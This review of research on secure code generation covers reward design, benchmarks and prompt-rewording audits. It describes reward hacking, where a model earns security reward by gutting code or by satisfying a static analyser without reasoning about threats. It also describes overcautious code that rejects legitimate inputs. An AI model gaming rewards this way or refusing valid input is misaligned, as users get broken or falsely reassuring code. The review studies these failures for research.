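SecPI's student imitates traces that somebody else chose, whereas reinforcement learning requires many tasks and a quick way to score the model's own attempts. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which introduces SecCoderX, gets both from datasets that other researchers built to train vulnerability detectors. These datasets contain real code from GitHub, with labels that identify the vulnerable samples and their CWEs, but not the requests that led people to write the code, so Wu and colleagues had to invent those requests.

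Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read a vulnerable code sample and generated five or ten situations in which a developer might write something similar. It then turned each situation into a coding request, in a randomly chosen language, that was likely to lead a programmer to make the same mistake. It was instructed not to mention or hint at the weakness. This produced about 24,000 requests covering 24 CWEs and five languages.

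One sample was C code that reads a default folder from a configuration file. Its weakness, CWE-59, is that a program may follow a link to a file it should not touch. Gemini adapted the sample for a build server, a deployment tool and a music program that loads plugins from folders its users choose. The music program request is for a function that keeps only paths to existing folders, with no mention of links or attackers. The build server request, however, includes an instruction to reject any path that leads outside the workspace, including by "other tricks", which reveals much of the threat despite the rule against hints. If many of the 24,000 requests do the same, SecCoderX's models get less practice with unstated threats than its design suggests.

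Static analysers, the obvious choice for checking the code, have limits as a source of reward. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) based 40% of the reward on an analyser called Bandit. In the pilot evaluation Bandit flagged none of the programs, so they all received the full security score, which therefore could not favour one over another. Wu and colleagues add that analysers are slow, cover a limited set of weaknesses and often need complete code that compiles.

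They trained a language model as the judge instead. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on analyses in which GPT-4.1 describes what the code does, lists weaknesses it might have, and then checks for each. They then trained the judge with reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. The model that writes the code gets only the request, but when the judge scores an attempt, it gets the code and the CWE that the request was designed to provoke, so it has to look for one known weakness.

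On four test sets, the judge flagged an average of 81% of the vulnerable samples, but about 41% of the samples it flagged were safe. Its F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error, was slightly higher than GPT-4.1's (67.9 against 66.3). This is good for such a small model, but its errors mean that the coding model often loses reward for safe code and sometimes earns it for unsafe code.

### A reward that discourages empty code

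A model that earns rewards only for secure code can cheat by writing almost nothing, because an empty function has no vulnerabilities. Tests would catch that, but Wu and colleagues considered it too expensive to write good ones for 24,000 tasks. They compare each attempt with the answer that the same model gave before training, on the assumption that a good fix leaves most of the program as it was:

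reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

- Format is 1 if the answer is laid out as a code block and 0 otherwise.
- Security is 2 if the judge finds the code free of the weakness and 0 if it does not.
- Length is 1 if the new program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the old one, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if it falls outside both ranges.
- Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the old program's structure survives, whatever the names of the variables.

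Suppose the model's original answer was 40 lines long and vulnerable. The table shows the reward for three new attempts, calculated with plausible similarity values.

| Attempt | Format | Security | Length | Similarity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure and intact, 44 lines | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6 |
| Insecure, 40 lines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Secure but gutted, 10 lines | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0.1 | 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1.1 = −3.4 |

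The last term of the formula matters most. Without it, the three attempts would score 4, 2 and 1, and a gutted program would score only slightly lower than a vulnerable one. The term is zero for insecure code, so an insecure attempt can still earn some reward by keeping the program's length. SecCoderX trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization, using ten attempts at each task, so these differences in score determine what the model learns.

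The formula also penalises secure programs that grow too much. SecPI's safe version of the greeting function is several times as long as the unsafe one, because C has no standard function for making text safe to display in a web page. SecCoderX would give the safe version a length score of −2 and a total somewhere between −3 and −7, depending on similarity, while the unsafe version would get 2. Wu and colleagues chose the limits because they believed most fixes add only a little code, such as an extra condition. That is probably true, but when a defence needs a lot of new code, the vulnerable version gets the higher reward.

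### What "10%" means

Wu and colleagues compared SecCoderX with two earlier methods, SafeCoder and ProSec. SafeCoder adds security examples to ordinary fine-tuning. ProSec, as Patir and colleagues summarise it, uses scenarios based on CWEs to elicit vulnerable code, then trains the model to prefer the repaired version. The main measure, the Effective Safety Rate, is the average functionality score across all tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, with insecure answers scored as 0. It resembles the secure pass rate but gives partial credit for code that partly works. The table averages it over two suites, CWEval and Meta's CyberSecEval.

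| Model | Before training | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 19.96% | 17.15% | 11.60% | 21.94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 28.44% | 19.49% | 13.08% | 31.91% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 32.45% | 20.15% | 20.53% | 35.82% |

SecCoderX was the only method that raised the models' scores. Wu and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 10%. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the score rose from 32.45% to 35.82%, or 3.4 percentage points. The losses they report for the earlier methods, between 14% and 54%, are also relative. They had to reproduce ProSec's result for the 7B Qwen model using ProSec data prepared for CodeLlama, so that comparison may be a little unfair to ProSec.

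Most of the gain comes from CyberSecEval, the weaker of the two suites. Its security scores come from the analyser that missed most of the vulnerable samples when Peng and colleagues checked it. It also has no functional tests, so Wu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade how well the code worked. On CWEval, which runs the code, the 7B Qwen model's score rose by only 1.4 points, from 32.91% to 34.31%. The 3B model gained 3.9 points and CodeLlama lost 0.9.

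A before-and-after example from CyberSecEval suggests how a model can learn to satisfy an analyser's checks. Asked for a C function that adds a slash to the end of a string, the untrained model copied the string with a function known for causing overflows, while the trained model used one that copies a fixed number of characters. But the first version had already set aside enough memory. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it would overflow only if the string grew between being measured and being copied. The new version is better practice, but the model could have learned it without learning to anticipate attackers.

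Wu and colleagues conclude that models already have the knowledge to write secure code and that a suitable reward brings it out. Their experiments give this some support. When they removed the security part of the reward and trained the 7B model on the rest, its combined score fell by 2.6 points, which was most of the gain from the full training. Using a larger model raised the score more. Without any security training, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B scored 41.83% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.97%. The models in the SecPI and SecCoderX experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results don't show how much the same training would add to a model like Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra.

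### Whether security training breaks working code

Developers will not use a model whose code is secure but doesn't work, and the early evidence was discouraging. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) took tasks that models had solved correctly and applied existing techniques for securing code. Much of the code became secure but stopped working, mainly because the techniques removed the vulnerable code or produced irrelevant text and garbage.

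Wu and colleagues found the same loss of functionality in the methods they compared. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises with no security content, the 7B Qwen model solved 79.9% at the first attempt before training, 62.1% after SafeCoder and 59.5% after ProSec. After SecCoderX it solved 82.7%, and the model's average functionality score on the security suites fell only from 57.3% to 56.3%. So a large loss of functionality is avoidable, at least for small models.

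The similarity part of the reward was meant to prevent such damage, and it did, but the combined score doesn't show this. When Wu and colleagues left it out, functionality fell by 5.6 points, but the combined score rose slightly, from 35.82% to 36.36%. The contrast was sharper on CWEval, where functionality fell from 56.1% to 47.0% while the combined score rose from 34.3% to 37.0%. With more freedom to depart from its old answers, the model broke more programs and also found more secure solutions. The combined score rewards those solutions and counts a broken program as no worse than a vulnerable one. A user might agree with that weighting, because people usually notice broken code the first time they run it, whereas a vulnerability can go unnoticed for years. But people who mostly write code with little to attack would get more failures and hardly any benefit.

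SecPI training lowers functional correctness by more than the description "a small drop in functional correctness" suggests. On LiveCodeBench, QwQ 32B lost 6.8 points and Qwen 14B-D lost 7, although the other two models gained slightly. On CWEval, dividing the secure pass rate by the secure share (the share of working code that is secure) gives the functional pass rate, which fell from about 84% to 71% for QwQ 32B and by between 5 and 11 points for the other three models. The secure pass rate still rose because much more of the working code was secure. The trained QwQ 32B had a higher secure share than the untrained model given the structured instruction (87.5% against 77.6%), but it wrote working code less often, so its secure pass rate was only 1.5 points higher.

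Overcautious code may explain part of this loss. The trained model's file-reading function rejects every filename that contains a slash, including those of harmless files in subfolders. Some of the loss may also come from the teacher. When QwQ 32B learned from its own traces instead of DeepSeek R1's, it lost 3.6 points on LiveCodeBench rather than 6.8, though it also gained less security. Wang and colleagues suggest mixing ordinary coding examples into the training, but SafeCoder and ProSec did this and still had large losses in the SecCoderX comparison.

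Other recent methods have avoided the trade-off. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) presents SafeEdit, which makes targeted changes to a model's internal parameters. The CodeGuard+ test suite runs functional tests and accepts code as secure only if two analysers agree. On that suite, SafeEdit raised the rate of code that was both correct and secure for all eight models, with relative gains of 5% to 20%. *SecureVibe* describes a training method that made coding agents' code more secure and raised their scores on SWE-bench Verified, the general bug-fixing test.

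## The view that models learn surface patterns and follow prompt cues

A model may score higher after security training only because it has learned which code usually goes with which request, without learning to think about attackers. For example, if its training examples include programmers lengthening an encryption key from 1,024 bits to 2,048, the model will probably write 2,048 the next time someone asks for a key. It would then pass the security test without considering who might try to break the encryption. If that is all the model has learned, it may write insecure code when a user words the same request differently.

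In *Position*, a short paper on the pitfalls of this research, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) question whether published gains reflect "genuine security reasoning" or pattern matching. They also argue that security is a worst-case property, so a good average on clear, cooperative requests is falsely reassuring. Researchers can test the sceptical view by rewording a request without changing what the program must do or who could attack it. A model that works out the threat should write the same defence for both wordings.

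### Three earlier methods

Most of the evidence concerns three methods older than SecPI and SecCoderX. He and Vechev (2023) introduced SVEN in *Large Language Models for Code*. SVEN leaves the model unchanged and adds a learned prefix before the prompt. The prefix consists of numbers in the same form as the model's internal states, and it influences everything the model writes afterwards. He and Vechev trained one prefix for secure code and another for insecure code, using about 1,600 programs from before and after security fixes on GitHub. Training pushed the model towards the secure or insecure version on the lines that a fix had changed, and kept it close to its usual behaviour on all other lines so that the code would still work.

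The SVEN experiments used CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, to measure security. CodeGen 2.7B, a small code-completion model, wrote secure programs 59.1% of the time without a prefix, 92.3% with the secure prefix and 36.8% with the insecure one. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) points out that developers who use a hosted agent cannot apply SVEN, because it requires access to the model's internals.

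*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder, which uses fine-tuning instead. Each security example, such as the one with the encryption key, contains a request and two programs, one secure and one insecure, that differ only in the parts that affect security. Training makes the secure version of those parts more likely and the insecure version less likely. To find examples, the researchers searched 145 million GitHub commits for likely security fixes and confirmed them with CodeQL, which left 465 examples covering 23 CWEs. They added SVEN's data and a much larger set of ordinary requests. GPT-4 wrote the security examples' requests and was told not to mention security, so the model trained on prompts that did not mention it. CodeLlama 7B then wrote secure code 91.2% of the time, as measured by CodeQL, compared with 66.6% after ordinary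 fine-tuning.

Nazzal, Khreishah and colleagues (2024), in *PromSec*, do not train the coding model at all. They improve the prompt in a loop:

1. The coding model writes a program from the user's prompt, and a static analyser counts the weaknesses.
2. If there are any, a separate neural network changes the program's structure to remove them while keeping the program similar to the original.
3. The coding model reads the repaired program and writes a prompt that could have produced it.
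4. The coding model writes a new program from that prompt, and the loop repeats until the analyser finds few or no weaknesses or the rounds run out.

All three methods got their security scores from static analysers. SafeCoder also used CodeQL to choose its training examples, and PromSec stops when the code passes its analyser's checks.

### The audit

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested all three methods on requests reworded by GPT-4o. Some rewordings replaced a technical comment with a novice's question. Others removed all comments but one, or reversed security advice, turning a comment about validating input into one about disabling validation. For PromSec, which starts from existing code in this audit, the researchers also tried changes such as adding lines of unused code.

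They first scored each method on its own tasks with its own analyser. SVEN's secure rate was 93.7% with the original wording. It fell by 13 points with reversed comments, 9 with novice questions and 2 when a short question was the only comment left. SafeCoder's fell from 89.0% to 80.6% with reversed comments and by 2 or 3 points with the other rewordings. In *Position*, Tessa and colleagues call one of these smaller drops "minor sensitivity rather than severe brittleness".

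PromSec's rate rose with every change, from 88% to as much as 98%. Tessa and colleagues suggest that confusing input leads to more rounds of repair. They also suspect PromSec had learned to satisfy its analyser.

The audit's second round used CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks whose unit tests check both that the code works and that it avoids the vulnerability. It also used two static analysers, CodeQL and Bandit, and had GPT-4o judge the code. According to the audit's abstract, static analysers overstate security by 7 to 21 times, 37% to 60% of "secure" outputs do not work, and only 3% to 17% of outputs are both secure and working under adversarial rewording.

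### Rewording and stricter measurement

These figures overstate the harm from rewording, because most of the loss appears with the original wording. The table compares CodeQL's results with the secure pass rate in the unit tests, both as shares of all expected outputs.

| Method | CodeQL, original wording | Secure pass rate, original wording | Secure pass rate, novice question | Secure pass rate, reversed comments |
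|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

Replacing CodeQL with unit tests lowered SVEN's score by 60 points, and rewording the prompt lowered it by at most another 4.5. The drops were 62 and at most 1.7 points for SafeCoder, and 85 and at most 10.2 for PromSec. The drops from rewording were large, however, relative to the scores that remained. With reversed comments, SVEN and PromSec lost more than three quarters of the secure, working programs they had left. With novice questions, SafeCoder lost more than half, though this was only about 11 programs out of 670.

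The abstract's 3% to 17% comes from a different calculation, which counts a program only if it passes both analysers, GPT-4o's check and the unit tests. That rate cannot exceed the pass rate for the unit tests alone, yet it does for every method and every wording. For SVEN and SafeCoder it almost exactly matches the pass rate for GPT-4o's check alone, which suggests that the unit tests were left out by mistake. By this calculation, SVEN and PromSec improved slightly with reversed comments. The figures in the table are probably more reliable. The 37% to 60% that do not work are also a share of all expected outputs, rather than of those an analyser had classed as secure.

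Some of the apparent loss of security comes from missing programs, which the audit counts as failures. SafeCoder produced 73.4% of the expected programs with the original wording but only 45.7% with novice questions, so its secure rate under CodeQL fell from 64.8% to 37.3%. Among the programs it did produce, CodeQL passed 88% before the rewording and 82% after it.

The very low secure pass rates may also have causes that have little to do with security training. The models are weak at programming in general. Even without SVEN, CodeGen 2.7B solved only 14% of HumanEval's short exercises on the first attempt. At least one unit test also contradicts its request. The request is to load a login token with Python's pickle format, which is unsafe for untrusted data, but the test supplies the token as JSON, so code that follows the request fails.

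Tessa and colleagues did not run the same models without the security methods, so their audit cannot show whether the methods helped or hurt. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) made that comparison on 1,140 general Python tasks in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (also published as *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*). They counted code as secure only if none of three analysers flagged it. PromSec lowered GPT-3.5's secure pass rate from 32.2% to 24.5% and GPT-4o's from 37.7% to 35.6%. SVEN and SafeCoder also lowered the rates of the models they were applied to.

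Dai and colleagues examined insecure programs by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite that stopped working when a method made them secure. Among the programs each method broke, SafeCoder had removed the risky code in 60%, SVEN in 75% and PromSec in 92%. These results support the sceptics at least as well as the rewording tests do. Someone who understands why a line is dangerous will usually replace it with a safe one that does the same job, whereas leaving it out requires only knowing that such lines are bad.

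### One wrong character

The audit used whole new comments, many of them hostile. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, made much smaller changes to prompts, the kind a hurried developer might make by accident. They tested CodeLlama 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen3-Coder 30B on the CWEval tasks, which are in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python.

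For every token (a word or part of a word) in a request, they made 18 variants of the request. Six changed one character of the token, six changed three characters, and six replaced the token with a similar one. That gave roughly 2,000 variants of each request. The models always chose the most likely next token, so repeating a request nearly always produced an equivalent result. If a variant produced a different result, the difference could therefore be attributed to the change.

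One task was to write a Python function that extracts an archive into a given folder. DeepSeek-Coder's original answer checked that every file would end up inside that folder. In the prompt's sentence about returning False if an error occurs, the researchers then replaced the comma after "otherwise" with a capital V. This changed neither the function's purpose nor what an attacker could do. But the new answer only checked that the archive and the folder existed, then extracted everything without checking where the files would go. An attacker could use a malicious archive to overwrite files elsewhere on the machine.

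Some mutations improved security. In one Python task, the function builds a web address from a user ID, which Qwen3-Coder originally inserted without checking. At certain points in the request, including the example ID, at least 70% of mutations led the model to check that the ID contained only letters and digits. In a similar task in C, mutating the examples removed a check. The examples showed only ordinary use, so a defence that depends on their exact spelling does not look like the result of thinking about an attacker.

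Overall, the mutations did more harm than good, especially for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. Qwen3-Coder was the most robust of the three and also had the highest secure pass rates on the original requests. Larger models were not always more robust. In a supplementary test, OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B was more fragile than Qwen2.5-Coder 3B.

The researchers' main chart counts a task as affected if at least 10 of its variants, or about one in 200, changed the result, so it does not show that a typical typo makes code insecure. In Python, many tasks were affected, but only a small fraction of the changes to each one mattered. Fewer tasks were affected in Go, but those were highly sensitive to the changes.

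The mutations also broke working code, and did so more often than they changed security alone. At least part of the fragility is therefore a general weakness of these models. When two ways of writing a function are almost equally likely, a small change anywhere in the request may be enough to tip the choice. That would explain why an irrelevant comma can matter, and why some changes help. It also means that a model can know about a defence and still include it more or less by chance. (Sternfeld and colleagues could partly predict the result from the model's internal state before it wrote any code.)

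Some mutations still made a statistically significant difference when the researchers sampled ten answers to each request with more randomness, so the effect did not depend on always choosing the most likely token. They did not test the leading closed models, which would have been too expensive and would not have given them access to internal states. They also did not test models with special security training, so the experiments show how fragile the security of an ordinary model's code can be, but not whether training makes it more robust.

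### Different words and missing information

Paraphrasing seems to matter much less on average. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, tested ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on 165 Python tasks. They wrote each request at four levels of clarity, from an expert's full specification to a novice's vague and sometimes contradictory description. None of the requests mentioned security. They also paraphrased every request twice, once by changing the words and sentence structures and once by reordering the information.

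The table shows what share of working programs had a vulnerability, averaged over the ten models, for three broad kinds of weakness. Each cell gives the result for the original request and then for the two paraphrases.

| Kind of weakness | Clearest requests | Vaguest requests |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6%, 12.4%, 13.7% | 49.8%, 49.8%, 53.0% |
| Handling of errors and unusual conditions | 23.1%, 21.1%, 20.9% | 58.6%, 54.8%, 53.0% |
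| Injection and similar flaws | 31.3%, 32.7%, 31.8% | 30.8%, 29.9%, 31.0% |

Paraphrasing changed these rates by less than 6 points, while vagueness more than tripled the rate for access control. If models were only matching familiar phrases, paraphrasing should have had a larger effect. But these averages are compatible with the mutation experiments, because if paraphrasing makes one program secure and another insecure, the average stays the same. The security check was also less direct than CWEval's, because it compared the code with experts' lists of risks instead of attacking the running program.

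The effect of vagueness suggests a milder version of the sceptical view, in which models depend on the request for information about the threat. If a request does not say who may view a record, the model has little basis for deciding whom to keep out, and a human programmer would have the same problem. Injection flaws were about as common with the vaguest requests as with the clearest. Defending against them depends less on details about access, since a program should handle untrusted input safely whoever its users are.

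### Obedience or ignorance

Defenders of training can object that some of the audit's rewordings are requests for insecure code. A model that follows a comment instructing it to skip a check may still recognize the risk. Following the comment can be the right response, for instance in a throwaway test script, although a tool sold as secure should probably at least warn the user.

The objection also applies to the novice questions. GPT-4o was instructed to write a request, in a student's voice, that "could plausibly cause" a model to produce vulnerable code. In one task, the original comment asked for a command to get a user's information, while the student's version asked how to run a shell command based on the username. Tessa and colleagues call the two requests equivalent, but only the student's version asks for a shell command, which is a risky way to do the job.

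SafeCoder's model lost 8.4 points when comments recommended unsafe code and less than 3 points with every other rewording. A plausible explanation is that the model followed the comments because it had been trained to follow instructions.

Following prompt cues is a poor explanation for SVEN. When He and Vechev put the comment "The following code is vulnerable" before a task, CodeGen 2.7B's security hardly changed, so such comments seem to have little effect on this model. When Tessa and colleagues used SVEN's insecure prefix, reversed comments raised the secure rate from 35.2% to 46.3%, whereas a model that followed the comments should have become less secure. It seems more likely that unfamiliar comments weaken the effect of either prefix, as the sceptics would expect. In He and Vechev's own rewording test, SVEN's secure prefix stayed at 100% throughout, but the test covered variations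 of only one database task.

Another objection is that the audited methods are out of date. SVEN and SafeCoder adjust small models that write code without reasoning first, and PromSec leaves the coding model untrained, so its results provide little evidence about what training can teach. A model trained with SecPI considers possible weaknesses each time before it writes code, so it may depend less on the exact wording of the request. However, gpt-oss 120B also reasons before it answers, and small mutations still changed the security of its code, though it was not trained with SecPI.

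No published study appears to test SecPI or SecureVibe with reworded prompts. Wang and colleagues tested SecPI on weaknesses and programming languages absent from its training data, but those tests don't show whether the trained model still looks for threats when a user phrases a familiar task in an unfamiliar way.

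## The view that the threat should be spelled out when the code is written

Even if a coding model has learned every common attack, it still has to work out which ones matter for the program it is writing, and a feature request provides little information about that. Supporters of a third view would instead use a security team's rulebook, a search tool or a second model to identify the relevant threats and add them to the request. The developer doesn't have to know the threats, and the approach also works with closed models because nobody has to retrain the coding model.

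*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* makes the case by separating two reasons for a bad security score. A model may be unable to write a defence, or it may be able to write one but not realise that the program needs it. Most benchmarks never state the requirement they test, so a bad score could come from either failure. If the second failure is common, stating the requirements should make code safer without any change to the model.

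Some requirements are also decisions that even a well-trained model could not infer from the request. Under the manual behind that study, organisations rate each application by its exposure, the sensitivity of its data and the harm a failure could do, and each level has its own requirements. This rating partly determines whether a website should refuse short passwords or lock an account after repeated failed logins, but a request for a login page will rarely include it.

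### Reminders that name no threat

A generic reminder to write secure code gives the model the least information, and its effect varies widely between tests. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the largest gain in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, which tested six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The average share of programs counted as safe rose from 21.8% on plain prompts to 84.3% when the prompt asked for secure code.

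However, a small classifier made those judgements without running the code. The tasks come from CyberNative, a public dataset that includes some explicit requests for a dangerous function. A reminder may help with those requests mainly by giving the model a reason to overrule part of what the user asked for, and that takes a different skill from noticing a threat that nobody mentioned.

Gains are smaller when researchers run the code and attack it. In BaxBench's published results, which *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* reproduces, Claude Opus 4.5 has a secure pass rate of 56.1% on plain prompts, 66.1% with a generic reminder and 68.6% with an oracle hint. The reminder achieved four fifths of the oracle hint's gain, with a smaller drop in the functional pass rate, which fell from 86.2% to 84.7% with the reminder and to 80.9% with the oracle hint.

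General advice has helped less in large existing projects. *RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 105 tasks from 30 Java projects. The security prompt contained five general rules, drawn from the standards of OWASP, a software security non-profit, and from the kinds of weakness in the benchmark. The rules often led to code that did not compile, and they helped some models but made others worse.

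No model wrote working, secure code for more than 8% of these tasks, so different results on a few programs could make the rules look useful or harmful. More than half of the tasks also concern one weakness, which lets an attacker insert false entries into a log. The results are a reason to doubt that general rules can help a model that often fails at the task itself. They are weaker evidence about the agents of late 2026, which write working code for most tasks of this size.

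### Lists that the model makes for itself

A model can also make its own list of threats before it writes code. Zhao and colleagues tested this on SusVibes with Claude 4 Sonnet under SWE-agent. The agent received descriptions of all CWE types in the benchmark. It had to select the ones most relevant to the task, save them in a file and then write the feature with those weaknesses in mind. In a separate condition, it received the correct CWE type as an oracle hint. Both conditions kept the generic reminder from the main experiments.

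| What the agent received | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic reminder only | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Reminder and its own list of CWEs | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Reminder and an oracle hint | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

With the self-made list, the number of secure solutions across 186 tasks rose by five, and the number of working ones fell by 13. The gain of five is small enough to be partly due to chance. Zhao and colleagues also compared individual tasks across the two conditions. Insecure solutions often became secure, but some secure solutions stopped working. The researchers suspect that the agent concentrated on security and neglected functional requirements or unusual cases.

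The agent selected an average of 7.2 CWE types per task, although a task usually has only one. Even so, its recall (the share of the correct types it included) was 0.667 for secure solutions and 0.561 for working but insecure ones. A real user's agent would have a harder task, because it would have to choose from the full CWE list of more than 900 types instead of the 79 in the benchmark.

Failing to identify the right type of weakness explains only part of the agent's failure. Using its own list, the agent wrote 66 solutions that worked but were insecure, and it had named the weakness in roughly 37 of them (a recall of 0.561). When the oracle hint told it the right type, 75 of the 103 working solutions still contained the flaw.

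This is a serious problem for the simplest form of the view, in which someone only has to name the weakness. An agent told only "CWE-208" would still have to find the timing difference in Django's login function and work out what a stranger could learn from it.

Looking for threats after writing has also had mixed results. Xu and colleagues had four small open models write a draft, diagnose its likely weakness and then repair it in a fresh session. On the CyberNative tasks, the share of programs that the classifier labeled safe rose from 17.8% for the drafts to 54.9% after repair, compared with 33.9% for a generic reminder. But Alibaba's Qwen3 8B did worse in Python with this procedure (19.0%) than with the reminder (28.2%). When the model missed a risk in its own draft, the repair step had no diagnosed weakness to fix.

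### A second model that names the risks

Xu and colleagues got better results on these tasks by giving the analysis to another model. Their system, BRACE, has three steps:

1. A second model, Google's Gemma 4 31B in the experiments, reads the coding task and lists a few CWEs that could plausibly arise.
2. A program discards any number that is not in the official CWE list. For the rest, it looks up the official description and the recommended defences.
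3. The coding model receives the original task followed by these entries, with an instruction to preserve the required function and avoid the weaknesses.

The second model gets no information about which weakness the benchmark tests for, so this help is realistic. The table shows how much the help added and how much the result depends on the scoring method.

| Test | How the code was scored | Plain prompt | Generic reminder | BRACE |
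|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberNative, four small open models | Classifier, security only | Not given | 33.9% | 91.2% |
| CyberNative, six commercial models | Classifier, security only | 21.8% | 84.3% | 95.4% |
| CWEval, six open models | Functional and security tests, best of ten attempts | 49.7% | 61.9% | 69.6% |
| BaxBench, Gemma 4 31B | Functional tests and real attacks | 33.8% | 37.3% | 42.2% |

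The main result, the rise from 33.9% to 91.2%, does not measure whether the programs worked. One CyberNative task is to copy a long text into a space too small for it, using a function that does not check the length. With BRACE, the model shortened the text and copied only what would fit, which is sensible but differs from the program requested. The classifier is also imperfect. It agreed with human reviewers on 84% of 142 generated Python programs.

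On the two suites that run the code, BRACE beat the reminder by 7.7 and 4.9 points. It lowered the functional pass rate by about 2 points on CWEval and 2.6 on BaxBench. On HumanEval's ordinary programming exercises, the average score hardly changed, though the smallest model lost 4.9 points. The gains are much smaller than the headline figure, but they are useful and the losses are modest.

The side experiments are good evidence that the choice of risks matters. When Xu and colleagues replaced the selected CWEs with random ones, the average on CyberNative fell from 91.2% to 44.2%. When they kept the right CWEs but supplied only their numbers and names, without descriptions or defences, the average was still 88.0%. The coding models could evidently already write the defences but needed the prompt to indicate which ones to use, at least for programs this short.

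Lists of three to five entries worked best, and with 100 entries the share of safe C++ programs fell below 40%. A company therefore needs some way to choose which entries to include with each request, rather than attaching its whole security manual every time.

### Past fixes and tests written in advance

*SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) added examples of how programmers repaired similar flaws. The team distilled 964 repairs from real projects into short descriptions and code fragments, and linked each one to its entry in the CWE list. When a request arrives, a planning model predicts the likely weaknesses and writes a fragment of vulnerable code for each. The system then searches for similar fragments under the predicted CWE and more specific related entries. A final check discards irrelevant repairs before the coding model receives them.

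One of the test tasks shows why a plain prompt can fail. The task is to write a C program that lists a directory's contents with the `ls` command. The prompt includes the source of the directory name but not what an attacker could do with it. Gemma 4 31B put the user's directory name straight into a command line, so the program would also have run any second command contained in the name.

On CodeGuard+, SEEK raised Gemma 4 31B's secure pass rate from 64.7% to 77.4% and lowered its functional pass rate from 93.6% to 89.6%. The secure pass rates of four other models rose by 4 to 9 points. The functional tests ran the code, while CodeQL checked its security. The baseline was a plain prompt, so a generic security reminder alone might have produced some of the gain. An ordinary search through the same repairs reached 73.4%, which leaves about 4 points for the rest of the design.

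Gadey and colleagues also report a secure pass rate of 85.2% on 23 tasks whose CWE had no stored repair. They take this as evidence that the system can apply lessons from related weaknesses. They may be right, but they give no plain-prompt score for those tasks. The rate is higher than SEEK's overall result, so the tasks may have been easier.

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a procedure that comes closer to writing a threat model before the code. The system, SecGent, first has a model describe an insecure way to do the task, then uses that description to find five relevant CWE entries. A testing agent chooses one weakness and specifies what an attacker could send and what harm would be visible. It turns this into a security test and writes a second test for ordinary use. The coding agent then writes the program without seeing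 the tests. If the program fails, the agent can try to repair it up to twice, and the system accepts a repair only if one test result improves and neither gets worse.

The table gives functional and secure pass rates on CWEval for two of the five models. The second row adds CWE entries found by searching with the task's wording, plus a general instruction to write secure code. In the third row, a reviewing agent assesses the code against the task, without any CWE entries.

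| Method | Qwen3-Coder 30B, functional and secure | Claude Sonnet 5.5, functional and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 76.5%, 54.6% | 84.7%, 81.2% |
| CWE entries in the prompt | 65.4%, 57.1% | 89.6%, 86.6% |
| General review | 78.7%, 56.5% | 89.9%, 87.9% |
| SecGent | 77.0%, 66.2% | 92.8%, 92.1% |

With the CWE entries alone, the Qwen model lost 11 points of functionality and gained only 2.5 points of working, secure code. In one task, for example, the function stores values for the header of a web reply, and an attacker could add header lines by including a line break. With the CWE entries, the model blocked line breaks but also limited the language setting to one language, so it rejected valid lists of languages. SecGent blocked the line breaks without restricting anything else.

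Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost no functionality from the extra text. But about 96% of its working programs were already secure on a plain prompt, so CWEval can barely measure whether the model overlooks threats. Most of SecGent's gain for this model came from making more programs work. That gain is useful, but a test written from the specification would probably achieve some of it without any security advice. The general review, which contained no security advice, did slightly better than the CWE entries.

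### Requirements from a rulebook

A rulebook can list what the program must do, whereas a CWE entry describes what might go wrong. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* tests the rulebook approach with a manual of security requirements and a server that matches words in the task to parts of the manual. In the main BaxBench run, a second model reviewed the requirements the server returned, typically kept 18 of 39, and passed them to Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote one web server for each of the 28 scenarios. Neither model saw the security tests.

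| What the model received | Working servers | Working and secure | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Delivered requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Oracle hint | 27 | 23 | 85% |

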